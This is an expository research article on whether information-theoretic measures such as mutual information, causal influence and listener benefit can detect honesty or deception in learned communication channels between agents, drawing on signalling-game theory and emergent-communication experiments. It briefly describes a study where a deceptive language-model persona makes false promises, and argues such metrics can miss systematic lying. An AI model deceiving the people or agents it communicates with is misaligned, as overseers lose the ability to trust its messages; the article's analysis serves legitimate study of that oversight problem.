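# Information-theoretic measures of honesty in learned communication channels

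## Signals, information and honesty: the basic concepts

A learned communication channel is a set of symbols that artificial agents can send to each other and learn to use through training, with no prior agreement about what the symbols mean. Researchers call the study of such channels emergent communication, or emergent language. *Emergent Language* (Peters, Waubert de Puiseau and colleagues, 2024), a survey of 181 publications, traces the field to a signalling game devised by the philosopher David Lewis. It dates the field's recent growth to 2016–2018, when researchers took up multi-agent reinforcement learning, in which several agents learn at once by trial and error from rewards.

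Much of this work is about whether the agents communicate at all, but anyone supervising them will also want to know whether their messages are honest. The usual tools for detecting communication come from information theory. Claude Shannon, who founded the field, deliberately left meaning out of it, so it is far from obvious that these tools can help assess honesty.

### How a symbol gets a use

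Lewis's game has two players, a sender and a listener. The sender sees the state, which is a fact about the world, and picks a message from a fixed list. The listener sees only the message and picks an act. The payoff depends on whether the act suits the state. Freeborn (2025), in *Compositional Understanding in Signaling Games*, defines the game formally with three sets (states S, messages M and acts A), the probabilities P of the states, and a payoff function u(s, a). A rule σ gives the probability that the sender picks each message in each state, and a rule ρ gives the probability that the listener picks each act after each message.

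At the start the messages mean nothing. The simplest learning rule that gives them meaning works like drawing balls from urns. The sender has one urn for each state, with one ball in it for each message. The listener has one urn for each message, with one ball in it for each act. In each round, the sender draws a ball from the urn for the current state and sends the message on it, and the listener draws an act from the urn for that message. If the act fits the state, each player puts the ball back and adds another of the same kind. If it doesn't, they only put the balls back. Suppose there are two states and two messages, and the first success comes from sending message 1 in state 0. The sender's chance of sending message 1 in state 0 then rises from 1/2 to 2/3. This makes another success of the same kind more likely, and each such success raises the chance further.

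With two equally likely states, communication is perfect if signal 0 goes with state 0 and signal 1 with state 1, or the other way round. Early luck determines which of these codes the players learn. *Reinforcement learning in signaling game* (Hu, Skyrms and Tarrès, 2011) reports a 2009 proof by Argiento and colleagues that urn learners in this smallest game end up with a one-to-one match. For larger games, Hu and colleagues prove that the players can settle permanently on a code with synonyms (two signals for one state) or bottlenecks (one signal for several states). In one of their examples, the code earns only 80% of the best possible payoff.

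Neural networks learn in a similar way. Lazaridou and Baroni (2020), in *Emergent Multi-Agent Communication in the Deep Learning Era*, describe a game in which a sender network sees two photographs, one marked as the target, and emits a single symbol. A listener network then has to pick out the target, and both networks receive a reward if it succeeds. A training rule called REINFORCE raises the weight on choices that led to reward and lowers it on the others. The resulting codes can be very strange. In a follow-up experiment they recount, agents trained on photographs of about 500 kinds of object played nearly as well when shown blobs of random noise, so their symbols can't have been names for objects such as dogs and cars. The symbols probably encoded some comparison of shallow visual properties.

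### Entropy and mutual information

Nobody can look up such a symbol in a dictionary, which is why researchers fall back on statistics that don't need one. The basic quantity is entropy, which Shannon (1948), in *A Mathematical Theory of Communication*, introduced as a measure of uncertainty. For a state S that takes the value s with probability p(s), it is

H(S) = −Σ p(s) log₂ p(s)

and the unit is the bit. A fair coin has an entropy of 1 bit. A coin that lands heads 90% of the time has 0.469 bits, and a certain outcome has none. Mutual information is the amount by which knowledge of the message M reduces this uncertainty on average:

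I(S; M) = H(S) − H(S | M) = Σ p(s, m) log₂ [ p(s, m) / (p(s) p(m)) ]

Here H(S | M) is the average uncertainty about the state that remains once the listener knows the message, and the sum on the right runs over every pair of state and message. Mutual information is symmetric in S and M, is never negative, and equals zero only when messages and states are independent.

Counting errors overstates how much information a channel carries, because the receiver doesn't know which digits are wrong. Shannon considered a source that sends 1,000 binary digits a second, of which one in a hundred arrives wrong. Subtracting the errors would give 990 bits a second, but the correct figure, the mutual information, is 919. If the noise is so bad that the received digits have nothing to do with the sent ones, half of them still come out right by luck. An error count would then give 500 bits a second, while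 the mutual information is zero, because flipping a coin at the receiving end would do just as well.

If two states are equally likely and a sender reports the true one 90% of the time, each correct pairing of state and message has probability 0.45 and each wrong pairing has probability 0.05. A listener who knows these probabilities and hears "0" should give state 0 a probability of 0.9. The remaining uncertainty is −(0.9 log₂ 0.9 + 0.1 log₂ 0.1), or 0.137 + 0.332 = 0.469 bits. The listener began with 1 bit of uncertainty, so the message conveys 0.531 bits.

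A sender that flips a coin to choose its message leaves the listener at even odds and conveys 0 bits. If a sender names the wrong state 90% of the time, a listener who hears "0" should give state 0 a probability of 0.1 and state 1 a probability of 0.9. These probabilities are the reverse of those for a sender that names the correct state 90% of the time, so the remaining uncertainty is again 0.469 bits and the message again conveys 0.531 bits. A sender that always lied would convey the full bit, more than the mostly truthful sender does.

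This follows from the formula. If we rename each message m as f(m), where f is one-to-one, then f(m) occurs exactly when m would have. It therefore has the same overall probability and the same joint probability with every state. The terms of the sum keep their values and at most change order, so the total stays the same. The habitual liar in the example is the truthful sender with the two labels swapped, so the total is the same for both. The argument holds for a vocabulary of any size.

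Shannon's theory leaves out meaning by design. He wrote that the "semantic aspects of communication are irrelevant to the engineering problem", and Weaver, introducing the theory in *Brief Excerpts from Warren Weaver’s Introduction*, warned that a message full of meaning and a piece of pure nonsense can be equal in information. Weaver added that the engineering side may still bear on the semantic side, and it does in at least one way. If the mutual information between the messages and what the sender observed is zero, the two are independent, and no way of interpreting the messages will do better than guessing.

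*Multi-Level Analysis of Communication in Multi-Agent LLM Games* (2026), an experiment in which language models exchange messages and then cooperate or defect, treats near-zero mutual information between an agent's message and its next action as the sign of lying. Two of its personas scored about 0.5 bits, and a deceptive one scored 0.02. The deceptive persona did make false promises, but its score was low because it made much the same promises whatever it did next. An agent that always announced the opposite of its next move would have scored as high as a perfectly honest one.

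### Reliability, convention and cheap talk

A channel's informativeness is the mutual information between messages and states, or between messages and the sender's later actions. Computing it requires only their joint statistics. Reliability is how often a message is true, so measuring it also requires fixing what the message means. The two informative senders above are 90% and 10% reliable if "0" stands for state 0, but 10% and 90% reliable if it stands for state 1.

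Farrell and Rabin (1996), in *Cheap Talk*, show that different conventions can serve the players equally well if both understand them. A company, Rayco, wants to give Sally a demanding job if her ability is high and an easy one if it is low. Sally knows her ability and wants the same. She can tell the truth in plain English, say "swordfish" for high ability and "sauerkraut" for low, or even state the opposite of the truth. As long as Rayco understands the code, she gets the right job every time. It would be odd to call the last version lying. When agents invent their own symbols, the listener's use of a message is probably the best available convention for what it means. By that standard, a sender whose listener has learned to read its messages in reverse is perfectly reliable whenever it names the wrong state. Language models, by contrast, write in English, where words already have conventional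 meanings.

Talk of this kind is called cheap talk, which Lazaridou and Baroni summarise as costless, non-binding and unverifiable. In Freeborn's notation, the payoff u(s, a) depends only on the state and the act. Farrell and Rabin argue that cheap talk can still be useful, because a misinformed listener acts badly, which also hurts the sender when the two players' interests are close enough. In their second example, the players no longer share an interest. Sally wants the demanding job whatever her ability, so Rayco learns nothing from a claim of high ability. In intermediate cases, she would like Rayco to think her somewhat better than she is. Vague talk can then convey information even though precise talk can't, as long as her wish to exaggerate is not too strong.

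Even when Sally and Rayco fully share interests, another stable outcome is what economists call babbling. Rayco ignores whatever Sally says, so she has no reason to say anything in particular, which makes Rayco right to ignore her. Farrell and Rabin dismiss this as absurd for people who share a language. But agents that begin with meaningless symbols share no language, so they start training in this state.

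### What honesty adds

Honesty depends on what the sender believes. In *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026) formally define an answer as truthful if it gives the actual value of the variable in question, and as honest if it gives the value that is most probable under the agent's own model of the world. An honest answer can therefore be mistaken, and a lie can happen to be true. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Definition of Lying and Deception* (2008) illustrates the second case with Sartre's story *The Wall*, in which a prisoner tells his interrogators that a comrade is hiding in the cemetery. The prisoner believes this is false, but the comrade happens to be there.

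In the two-state example, suppose one sender has a sensor that is wrong 10% of the time and always reports what the sensor shows. Another has a perfect sensor but misreports at random 10% of the time. Both produce the same joint distribution of states and messages, so both convey 0.531 bits and are 90% reliable under the plain convention. Only the first is honest, but no amount of data on states and messages can distinguish them. An investigator would need a record of what each sender observed or, better, what it believed. Friedl and colleagues point out that an AI system's beliefs may be hidden even from its developers. They also prove that if a training method does not favour some equally capable agents over others, and the evaluator would err in some situation outside training, then feedback on behaviour alone cannot guarantee an honest agent, even if that feedback is perfect throughout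 training.

Some philosophers think honesty requires more than saying what you believe. In another of the Encyclopedia's cases, John asks Mary whether she has seen her ex-boyfriend Valentino this week. Mary answers, truly, that Valentino has been ill for a fortnight, but she had a date with him the night before. Nejati-Mehr, Friedl and Ward (2026), in *Honesty and Its Limits*, count this as clear dishonesty and define an honest act by whether it gives the other party objective reasons for trust. Their account also makes honesty relative to the listener. For example, Moritz tells two friends, Bella and Kin, to meet him at 16.15. His statement is honest towards Kin, who knows that Bella is always fifteen minutes late and that Moritz really means 16.30, but dishonest towards Bella, who doesn't know this.

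A workable definition for message channels combines both views by treating honesty as saying what one believes to be true, under the convention the listener uses, without aiming to mislead. A small neural network may not have beliefs or aims in the required sense. Nejati-Mehr and colleagues would use the word "honesty" only for systems that it is appropriate to treat as persons.

Incentives can also make informativeness a poor guide to whether a sender is lying. *Truth and Deception* (2026) presents an economic model in which lying and deceiving carry separate costs. Surprisingly, the message in this model becomes fully informative when the cost of lying is very small.

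### Three ways to measure a channel

Researchers use three families of measure. Mutual information measures the statistical dependence between an agent's messages and what it observes or does, which Lowe, Foerster and colleagues (2019) call positive signalling in *On the Pitfalls of Measuring Emergent Communication*. When messages are free text, researchers must first convert each one into a number. *Truthful AI Advisors* (2026), an honesty benchmark for language models, fits a decoder to do this. Causal influence measures positive listening, which is how much the listener's behaviour changes when the experimenter changes the message and holds all else fixed. Listener benefit is the listener's expected payoff with the channel minus its expected payoff without it.

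The two-state game shows that they differ. The listener earns 1 for naming the right state and 0 otherwise, so it averages 0.5 without any messages.

| Sender | Listener | Mutual information | Does changing the message change the act? | Listener benefit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True 90% of the time | Takes messages at face value | 0.531 bits | Yes | +0.4 |
| True 90% of the time | Ignores messages | 0.531 bits | No | 0 |
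| Flips a coin | Takes messages at face value | 0 bits | Yes | 0 |
| False 90% of the time | Takes messages at face value | 0.531 bits | Yes | −0.4 |
| False 90% of the time | Reads messages in reverse | 0.531 bits | Yes | +0.4 |

Only the benefit column distinguishes a listener deceived by the habitual liar from a listener with a truthful sender. However, a listener who has seen through the liar has the same benefit, +0.4, as the listener with a truthful sender.

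Three questions remain. Do any of these numbers, alone or together, provide evidence about honesty? Can they track a signal's reliability during training, while the sender's habits and the listener's interpretation of them are both still changing? And do they help people oversee language models that write to each other in ordinary English?

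## A three-state signalling game in which misleading signals still inform

In his 2010 book *Signals*, the philosopher Brian Skyrms used a small game to argue that deception can be a stable part of communication. The game is a good first test of whether information measures reveal anything about honesty, because it is simple enough to work through by hand. It has three equally likely states and three acts. *Content in Simple Signalling Systems* (Shea, Godfrey-Smith and Cao, 2017) gives the payoffs as follows, with the sender's payoff first in each cell and the listener's second.

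| | Act 1 | Act 2 | Act 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| State 1 | 2, 10 | 0, 0 | 10, 8 |
| State 2 | 0, 0 | 2, 10 | 10, 8 |
| State 3 | 0, 0 | 10, 10 | 0, 0 |

In *Toward a Formal Analysis of Deceptive Signaling*, Fallis and Lewis (2017) illustrate the table with a story about animals choosing where to mate. A female is terrestrial (state 1), amphibious (state 2) or purely aquatic (state 3). The male can take her to dry land (act 1), into the water (act 2) or to the beach (act 3). An aquatic female can mate only in the water, so both prefer to go there. Terrestrial and amphibious females do best on the beach, but the male does slightly better on dry land with a terrestrial female and in the water with an amphibious one.

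The sender therefore has a reason to be vague. Suppose it sends message A in states 1 and 2 and message B in state 3. After A, the listener assigns a probability of 1/2 to each of states 1 and 2. Act 1 or act 2 would earn it 10 half the time, or 5 on average, while act 3 earns 8 in either state, so it chooses act 3. After B, it chooses act 2. These strategies form a Nash equilibrium because neither player can do better by changing only its own.

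The sender now earns 10 in every state, and the listener averages (8 + 8 + 10)/3 = 8.67. Without messages, the listener would do best by always choosing act 2, which averages (0 + 10 + 10)/3 = 6.67. If it always knew the state, it would earn 10. The listener starts with log₂ 3 = 1.585 bits of uncertainty. Message A arrives two-thirds of the time and leaves 1 bit, and B leaves none, so an average of 0.667 bits remains and the messages convey 0.918 bits.

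In another equilibrium, the sender sends A in state 1 and B in states 2 and 3. The listener chooses act 1 after A and act 2 after B, and earns 10 every time. The sender would much prefer act 3 in states 1 and 2, but no message will get the listener to choose it.

| Code | Sender's average | Listener's average | Information in the messages |
|---|---|---|---|
| No messages | 4 | 6.67 | 0 bits |
| States 1 and 2 share a message (the sender's favourite) | 10 | 8.67 | 0.918 bits |
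| States 2 and 3 share a message (the listener's favourite) | 4.67 | 10 | 0.918 bits |
| A different message for each state | 4.67 | 10 | 1.585 bits |

Mutual information is the same for the sender's favourite code as for the listener's, so it doesn't measure whether the messages distinguish the states the listener needs to tell apart.

### Skyrms's definition of deception

Skyrms, whom Fallis and Lewis quote, calls a signal misleading if it lowers the probability of the true state or raises the probability of a false one. He calls a misleading signal deceptive if the sender sends it systematically and gains by it at the listener's expense. He measures the sender's gain and the listener's loss against what each would have earned if the listener had known the state.

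In the sender's preferred code, message A meets every condition for deception. When the sender sends it in state 1, the probability of state 2, which is not the actual state, rises from 1/3 to 1/2. The sender earns 10 instead of 2, and the listener earns 8 instead of 10. The same is true in state 2, so on this definition the sender deceives the listener in two rounds out of three. Skyrms modified the game so that every message counted as deceptive, and took this to refute Kant's claim that universal deception is impossible.

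Yet a listener who shut off the channel to escape the deception would earn 2 points less per round on average. The benefit of message A comes entirely from state 1, where it raises the listener's payoff from 0 to 8. In state 2 it lowers the payoff from 10 to 8, because without a message the listener would have chosen act 2. Across the rounds in which A arrives, the listener averages 8 rather than 5. The deception therefore leaves the listener worse off than full knowledge would, but better off on average than receiving no messages.

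Fallis and Lewis object to the definition on other grounds. A street performer hides a ball under one of three cups. You lift the third cup and find nothing, so the probability of each of the other two rises from 1/3 to 1/2. One of those cups is also empty, so a false possibility has become more probable, but nobody would say you had been misled. Message A shifts the probabilities in the same way.

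They propose instead that a signal misleads only if it makes the listener's probabilities less accurate overall. Philosophers disagree about the best measure of accuracy, but the candidate measures give the same result in this case. One of them, the Brier score, adds up the squared gaps between each probability and the truth (1 for the true state, 0 for the others), so a lower score is more accurate. In state 1, message A lowers the score from 0.667 to 0.5. By this standard, neither the sender's favourite code nor Skyrms's modified game contains misleading signals.

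The same game does have equilibria that Fallis and Lewis regard as deceptive. In one of them, the sender sends message A with probability 7/9 and B with probability 2/9 in state 1, reverses these probabilities in state 2, and always sends C in state 3. After A, act 1 would earn the listener 7.78 on average, less than the 8 it gets from act 3. The listener therefore chooses act 3 after both A and B, and both players earn what they earned in the sender's favourite code. But when the sender sends A in state 2, the listener's probability for the true state falls from 1/3 to 2/9, and the Brier score rises from 0.667 to 1.21. The same happens when it sends B in state 1, so the sender misleads the listener in about 15% of rounds.

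This mixed code carries more information than the code the sender prefers, 1.08 bits against 0.918, because A and B now partly indicate which state is true. Someone tracking only mutual information would think the channel had improved, even though deception by Fallis and Lewis's standard had just begun and the listener's benefit had not changed.

The sender already earned 10 in every state by being vague, so it is unclear what it gains by misleading. Fallis and Lewis reply that the misleading code is an equilibrium and earns the sender the maximum, so it does not persist by accident. That seems a weak sense of benefit. They have a better example in another game, where a misleading signal becomes more common because it gives the sender a higher payoff than the alternative. That deception is temporary, and the codes at the start and end of the process mislead nobody.

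### What a message would have to mean to be false

Accuracy is only part of the problem, because a lie also needs content that can be false. The forum essay *Maybe Lying Can't Exist* gives the example of a speaker who says "dog" while pointing to a dog 80% of the time and to a tree the other 20%. The word might mean a dog, in which case the speaker sometimes lies. Or it might mean "a dog with probability 0.8 and a tree with probability 0.2", in which case the speaker is always accurate.

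*Propositional content in signalling systems* (Birch, 2014) shows that signals cannot be false under Skyrms's theory of meaning. Skyrms takes a signal to mean that the true state is one of those it has not ruled out. For the signal to be false, the sender would have to send it in a state that it rules out, but a signal rules out a state only if the sender never sends it in that state.

Birch proposes that a message means whatever it would indicate at the separating equilibrium nearest to the players' current habits. In a separating equilibrium, each state has its own message. He tests this on the Philip Sidney game, in which a healthy or needy animal can ask a donor for water by sending a signal that reduces its own fitness. In some equilibria, all needy animals signal, and so do some healthy ones. At the nearest separating equilibrium, usually only needy animals would signal. The signal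 therefore means "I am needy", and it is false when a healthy animal sends it.

In Skyrms's game, if "nearest" means the smallest change in the sender's habits, the separating code nearest to the mixed code reserves A for state 1. This account therefore counts A as false in state 2, as Fallis and Lewis would expect. It gives no clear answer for the sender's favourite code, because A could just as easily come to stand for state 1 as for state 2. Birch acknowledges that his account struggles with such ties. Its answers also depend on how the theorist divides the world into states. A monkey that gives its leopard alarm for a cheetah sends a false signal if leopards and cheetahs are separate states, but a true one if "large cat" is a single state.

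Shea and colleagues start from payoffs. The functional content of a message, as they define it, consists of the states that help to explain why both players keep using it. The definition applies only at an equilibrium that some selection process, such as evolution or learning, maintains. The calculation goes as follows:

1. Work out each player's baseline, which is its average payoff when the listener does the best it can without messages.
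2. Find the states in which the sender sends the message and both players earn more than their baselines.
3. For each such state, take the smaller of the two players' gains and multiply it by the state's probability given the message.
4. Rescale the results so that they sum to one.

In Skyrms's game the baselines are 4 for the sender and 6.67 for the listener. After message A in the sender's favourite code, the sender gains 6 and the listener gains 1.33 over these baselines, in both state 1 and state 2. The functional content of A is therefore (0.5, 0.5, 0), or "state 1 or state 2", which is true whenever the sender sends it. Shea and colleagues conclude that the sender is strategically withholding information, not deceiving. But their baseline is an average over all the states, so it does not show the listener's loss in state 2. The same calculation for the mixed code gives (7/9, 2/9, 0),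 which again amounts to "state 1 or state 2". On their account, A is therefore true even where Birch's account would make it false and Fallis and Lewis find it deceptive.

Shea and colleagues use a courtship game as a case of real deception. A quarter of males are high-quality and the rest are low-quality. All males want to mate, but a female gains only from a high-quality male. High-quality males always send a costly signal, a third of low-quality males send it too, and females accept half of those who signal. Both sides gain only when a high-quality male sends the signal and the female accepts, so the signal's functional content is "high quality", and it is false when a low-quality male sends it. The signals carry 0.311 bits about male quality. But a female earns 1 on average, the same as she would earn by refusing everyone, because her gains from high-quality males only offset her losses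 from low-quality ones.

Fireflies are a harder case. Females of the genus *Photuris* imitate the mating signals of another genus, *Photinus*, and eat the males that respond. Skyrms regarded this as obvious deception. Suppose that before any signal, a male is equally likely to be near a mate, a predator or neither. The signal rules out "neither" and raises the other two probabilities to 1/2, just as in the trick with the cups. In 2017 Fallis and Lewis therefore accepted that the predator, though sneaky, does not deceive the male once the mimicry is established. The mimicry did mislead males when it was new, because the signal then made a mate much more probable than a predator.

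This is hard to believe, and Fallis and Lewis later changed their minds. *Animal deception and the content of signals* (Fallis and Lewis, 2021) proposes a new account of content on which mimicry does mislead the male. Functional content leads to the same conclusion more directly. The male and the signalling female both gain only if she is a potential mate, so the signal means that she is one, and it is false when the predator sends it. But to apply this reasoning to a learned channel, one must know both players' payoffs and be sure that their habits have settled, and neither can be determined from mutual information.

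### Judging the whole code

Martínez (2019), in *Deception as Cooperation*, argues that it is a mistake to judge messages one at a time. The sender encodes states and the listener decodes messages into acts, so together they form a single channel from states to acts. He analyses this channel with rate-distortion theory, which studies how much information is needed to keep errors below a given level. Each payoff is converted to a distortion between 0 (the best payoff in the table) and 1 (the worst). In Skyrms's game, distortion is 1 minus a tenth of the payoff. Because the two players have different payoffs, Martínez calculates the minimum mutual information between states and acts that keeps both players' average distortions within given limits.

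In the sender's favourite code, the sender's distortion is 0 and the listener's is 0.133. In the listener's favourite code, the sender's distortion is 0.533 and the listener's is 0. Both codes use 0.918 bits, and no achievable pair of distortions requires more. Since the same number of bits, used for different distinctions, would reduce the listener's distortion from 0.133 to 0, that distortion can't be due to too little information.

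A range of compromises lies between these two codes, and in each one neither player can gain unless the other loses. At the midpoint the sender averages 7.33 and the listener 9.33. A code with a separate message for each act can achieve this. In state 1 the sender calls for act 1 with probability 0.3 and act 3 with probability 0.7. In state 2 it calls for act 2 with probability 0.7 and act 3 with probability 0.3, and in state 3 it always calls for act 2. In state 2, the message for act 3 lowers the probability of the true state from 0.333 to 0.3. The message is misleading by Skyrms's standard and by Fallis and Lewis's, even though it belongs to a code that might have been designed to be fair to both sides. Martínez adds that if the sender manipulates the listener in one equilibrium, the listener manipulates the sender in the other, by refusing to choose act 3.

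He has a point about fairness but recognises that the midpoint is not an equilibrium. A sender pursuing its own payoff would always call for act 3 in states 1 and 2. Outside designers could impose the fair code, but agents that each learn from their own rewards would have no reason to keep using it. The forum post *Comment on “Deception as Cooperation”* accepts much of Martínez's analysis but distinguishes messages that reflect what matters for the listener's decision from messages designed to control that decision. This distinction concerns why the sender chose the code, which the code's statistics may not reveal.

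### Lies that everyone expects

*Lying and Deception in Games* (Sobel, 2019) avoids some of these disputes by separating three ideas that are often all called "deception". It defines a lie as a message whose accepted meaning the sender believes to be false. A message is deceptive if another available message would have brought the listener's beliefs closer to the truth, in a precise sense. It is damaging if another message would have led the listener to an act with a better payoff.

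By this definition, Farrell and Rabin's Sally does lie when she states the opposite of the truth, even though Rayco knows her code and gives her the right job. Sobel proves that any cheap-talk equilibrium in which the listener's choices vary can take this dishonest form, because swapping labels leaves the incentives unchanged. Lies that the listener fully anticipates therefore need not impede communication. His everyday example is the inflated letter of recommendation, which employers know how to discount.

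A message can also be damaging without being deceptive. If A and B are the only messages in the sender's favourite code, A is not deceptive in Sobel's sense, because in states 1 and 2 the alternative, B, would convince the listener of state 3. But A is damaging in state 2, because B would have led the listener to choose act 2 and earn 10 instead of 8, despite giving them a false belief. If the players also had a message that the listener took as proof of state 1, A would become deceptive in state 1, although nothing about A had changed. Sobel considered using the listener's prior beliefs as the benchmark instead, but rejected this partly because a sender might then have no way to avoid deception.

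*Deception in Sender–Receiver Games* (Martínez, 2015) presents games in which deceptive signals can be arbitrarily frequent without undermining the transfer of information. These games challenge the philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith's proposal that a use of a signal is deceptive if it would undermine the listener's reason to respond were it to become more common. Fallis and Lewis dispute one of Martínez's examples, in which they think the listener would eventually change its response, but they agree that deception need not be self-defeating. In their mixed code, act 3 would remain the listener's best response to A even if the sender always sent A in state 2.

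### Information without common interest

In all these examples, the players' interests at least partly overlap. Godfrey-Smith and Martínez (2013), in *Communication and Common Interest*, investigated how much overlap communication requires. They generated random games with three equally likely states, three messages and three acts, drawing each payoff from the whole numbers between 0 and 99. For each game, they used a standard algorithm to search for Nash equilibria in which the listener's acts carried information about the state. The listener could learn about the state only through messages, so any such information shows that the messages were informative and the listener used them.

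Their main measure of common interest, C, compares how the two players rank the acts in each state. There are three pairs of acts per state, nine in all, and C is the share of pairs on which the players do not have opposite preferences. It is 1 if they rank the acts identically in every state and 0 if their rankings are always reversed. Skyrms's game scores 7/9 if ties count as agreement, so its players' interests overlap considerably.

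Godfrey-Smith and Martínez examined 1,500 games at each level of common interest, C. The proportion with an informative equilibrium rose steadily with C but did not reach 100% even at C = 1, because in about a ninth of the games at that level a single act is best in every state and the listener doesn't need messages. *Common Interest and Signaling Games* (Martínez and Godfrey-Smith, 2015) reports that common interest also strongly predicts how much information passes between players whose strategies evolve.

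When C was zero, a small number of games still had informative equilibria, and the true number may be higher, since the algorithm can miss some. To show how this is possible, Godfrey-Smith and Martínez constructed a simple example, again with the sender's payoff first:

| | Act 1 | Act 2 | Act 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| State 1 | 5, 5 | 6, 0 | 0, 6 |
| State 2 | 2, 4 | 0, 6 | 6, 0 |
| State 3 | 2, 1 | 3, 0 | 0, 3 |

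The sender sends A in state 1, B in state 3, and A or B at random in state 2. After A, the listener chooses act 1. It would prefer act 3 in state 1, but A might have been sent in state 2, where act 3 would earn it nothing. After B, the listener chooses act 2 with probability 2/3 and act 3 with probability 1/3. The acts carry 0.67 bits of information about the state.

The players' interests are arguably not wholly opposed, because act 1 in state 1 gives each of them nearly its best payoff. Godfrey-Smith and Martínez therefore devised a stricter measure, which also takes into account whether the players agree on which acts are better than average in each state. They found informative equilibria even where this measure was zero. They do not claim that such equilibria exist in games where one player's gain is always the other's loss.

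In the example, the listener's average payoff is 3.33 and the sender's is 3. Both would get the same averages if there were no messages and the listener always chose act 1. The listener could therefore stop reading the messages without lowering its average payoff, and the 0.67 bits would disappear.

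## Matrix games in which agents signal and nobody listens

In the last example, the listener could have ignored its messages without doing any worse. Lowe and colleagues trained neural networks in which the listeners almost completely ignored the messages, even though these revealed the senders' next moves. An observer who saw only the message logs would have concluded that the agents were announcing their plans, and might then have asked whether the announcements were honest.

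### The games

Two agents each choose an action, and the pair of actions determines what each earns. Before acting, they exchange messages that don't affect the payoffs. One agent, picked at random, sends a symbol, the other sees it and sends one back, and then both act at once. Each agent has 2, 4 or 8 actions, with 4, 6 or 10 symbols respectively. Both see the full payoffs of both players, so unlike the sender in Lewis's game, neither has a private fact to report. About the only useful thing a message could convey is what its sender is going to do.

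Each agent is a small neural network. Two shared layers process the payoffs and messages, and separate output layers produce the symbol and the action. Lowe and colleagues trained the networks with REINFORCE for 250,000 rounds and usually averaged their results over ten runs.

When the payoffs stayed the same in every round, the agents did not learn to communicate. In the Prisoner's Dilemma they settled into mutual defection and earned 1 each, instead of the 3 each they would have earned by cooperating. In the Battle of the Sexes, where two players want to go out together but prefer different venues, they settled on one venue. An agent that always faces the same game can adapt to the other's habits without any messages. Lowe and colleagues therefore redrew every payoff in every round from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 3. This made the other agent's next action harder to predict,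 and the players' interests overlapped in some rounds and conflicted in others.

### Four measures of the same channel

Speaker consistency is I(A; M), the mutual information between an agent's message M and its own next action A. Lowe and colleagues estimated it by counting how often each message came before each action. The figures in this experiment are in nats, the unit for natural logarithms (1 nat is 1.443 bits). With two actions, speaker consistency can't exceed ln 2, or 0.693. Peters and colleagues use a broader version that relates the message to the agent's whole history of states and actions. In either version, an agent that always promises to cooperate and always does so has a speaker consistency of zero, because its messages and actions never vary.

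Context independence measures whether each concept has its own word. For each concept c, which might be a colour, a number or an action, one finds the message mᶜ that points to it most strongly, meaning the one with the highest p(c | m). Then

CI = (1/|C|) Σ p(mᶜ | c) p(c | mᶜ)

where |C| is the number of concepts and the sum runs over them. Suppose a sender uses two words interchangeably for action 1 and a third word for action 2. Action 1 contributes 0.5 × 1 and action 2 contributes 1 × 1, so context independence is 0.75. Yet the message reveals the action completely. The measure penalises synonyms, and speaker consistency doesn't.

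Neither measure involves the listener. Instantaneous coordination does, because it uses the formula for speaker consistency but pairs one agent's message with the other agent's action. However, it can miss the message's influence because it pools all the games. Suppose half the games reward the listener for matching the sender's action and half reward it for doing the opposite. The sender announces its action truthfully, choosing each action equally often, and the listener always makes the best reply. Whichever action the sender announces, the listener plays action 1 in half the games and action 2 in the other half. All four combinations of message and reply are equally common, so instantaneous coordination is zero, even though the listener relied on every message. Lowe and colleagues make the same argument for their randomly drawn payoffs, where each action is equally often the best reply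 to a truthful announcement.

They treat a positive score as sufficient evidence of listening. That seems too generous when both agents can see the payoffs, because the payoffs could influence both the sender's message and the listener's action even if neither agent reads any messages.

Their own proposal, the causal influence of communication, avoids both problems by changing the message within a single game. The one-step version, which looks only at the listener's next action, works as follows:

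1. Generate a new game, which fixes what each agent sees.
2. For each possible message m, read from the sender's network the probability p(m) of sending it in this game.
3. Feed m to the listener's network, leave the rest of its input alone, and read off the probability p(a | m) of each action.
4. Average these probabilities over the messages, weighted by p(m), to get p(a).
5. Compute Σ p(m) p(a | m) log [ p(a | m) / p(a) ] over all messages and actions.
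6. Repeat for many games and take the mean.

Step 5 gives the mutual information between message and reply within one game. In the example with matching and opposite games, the message fully determines the reply in every game, so an experimenter who tried both announcements equally often would measure a causal influence of 0.693, the maximum. Instantaneous coordination in the same example was zero.

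### Scrambling the messages

Once the payoffs varied, the usual signs of communication appeared. In the 2×2 games, speaker consistency was 0.202, compared with 0.001 for randomly generated messages. A sender with two equally common actions would score about 0.202 if it correctly named its next action 81% of the time. Context independence was 0.408, compared with 0.137 for random messages. When Lowe and colleagues charted the choices of one trained pair, one agent's symbols clearly matched its next action. Alone, these results would suggest that the agents had learned to announce their moves because both gained by it.

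To test this, Lowe and colleagues trained new agents in the same way but replaced every message with a random symbol before any agent saw it, so nothing an agent sent could affect the other agent during training. They computed speaker consistency from the original messages.

| Speaker consistency (nats) | 2×2 | 4×4 | 8×8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 0.202 | 0.510 | 0.541 |
| Messages scrambled before delivery | 0.198 | 0.487 | 0.597 |
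| Untrained message layer | 0.171 | 0.428 | 0.686 |
| Separate networks for messages and actions | 0.028 | 0.124 | 0.020 |

Scrambling the messages made no detectable difference. In the 2×2 games, the agents earned 1.42 per round with scrambled messages and 1.43 with intact ones, a difference well within the margin of error.

The agents' messages correlate with their actions because the network computes both from shared layers. To choose actions well, the network has to sort games by the action they call for, and it has done so by the last shared layer. The message layer receives the same sorted features. If one feature is high when action 1 is best and low when action 2 is best, almost any weights connecting it to the symbols, even random ones, will make some symbols more likely before action 1 and others more likely before action 2. This is why agents whose message layer received no training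 still scored 0.171 for speaker consistency in the 2×2 games. In the 8×8 games, their score was the highest in the table.

When Lowe and colleagues gave each agent separate networks for messages and actions, with no shared parameters, the figure for 2×2 games fell to 0.028. They say the effect disappears completely, which slightly overstates the result for the 4×4 games, where about a quarter of it remained. Both networks still took the same payoffs as input, so any message that varied with the payoffs could be somewhat related to the action.

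The pattern also held when the agents remembered the previous five rounds and learned by a different algorithm. In that version, speaker consistency in the 2×2 games was 0.169 with ordinary training, 0.195 with scrambled messages and 0.016 with separate networks.

Listeners in the ordinary games ignored messages even though the messages predicted the sender's action. To find out why, Lowe and colleagues trained small models, called probes, to predict that action from part of the listener's input or from its network's last hidden layer. Removing the message from the input did not significantly reduce the probes' accuracy, because the payoffs, which the listener could see, already provided any information the message gave about the action. The message and the action are related across all games, but within a game whose payoffs the listener knows, the message adds almost no information about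 the action.

This limits what the experiment can show. Unlike a listener in Lewis's game, these listeners did not pass up valuable information by ignoring the sender.

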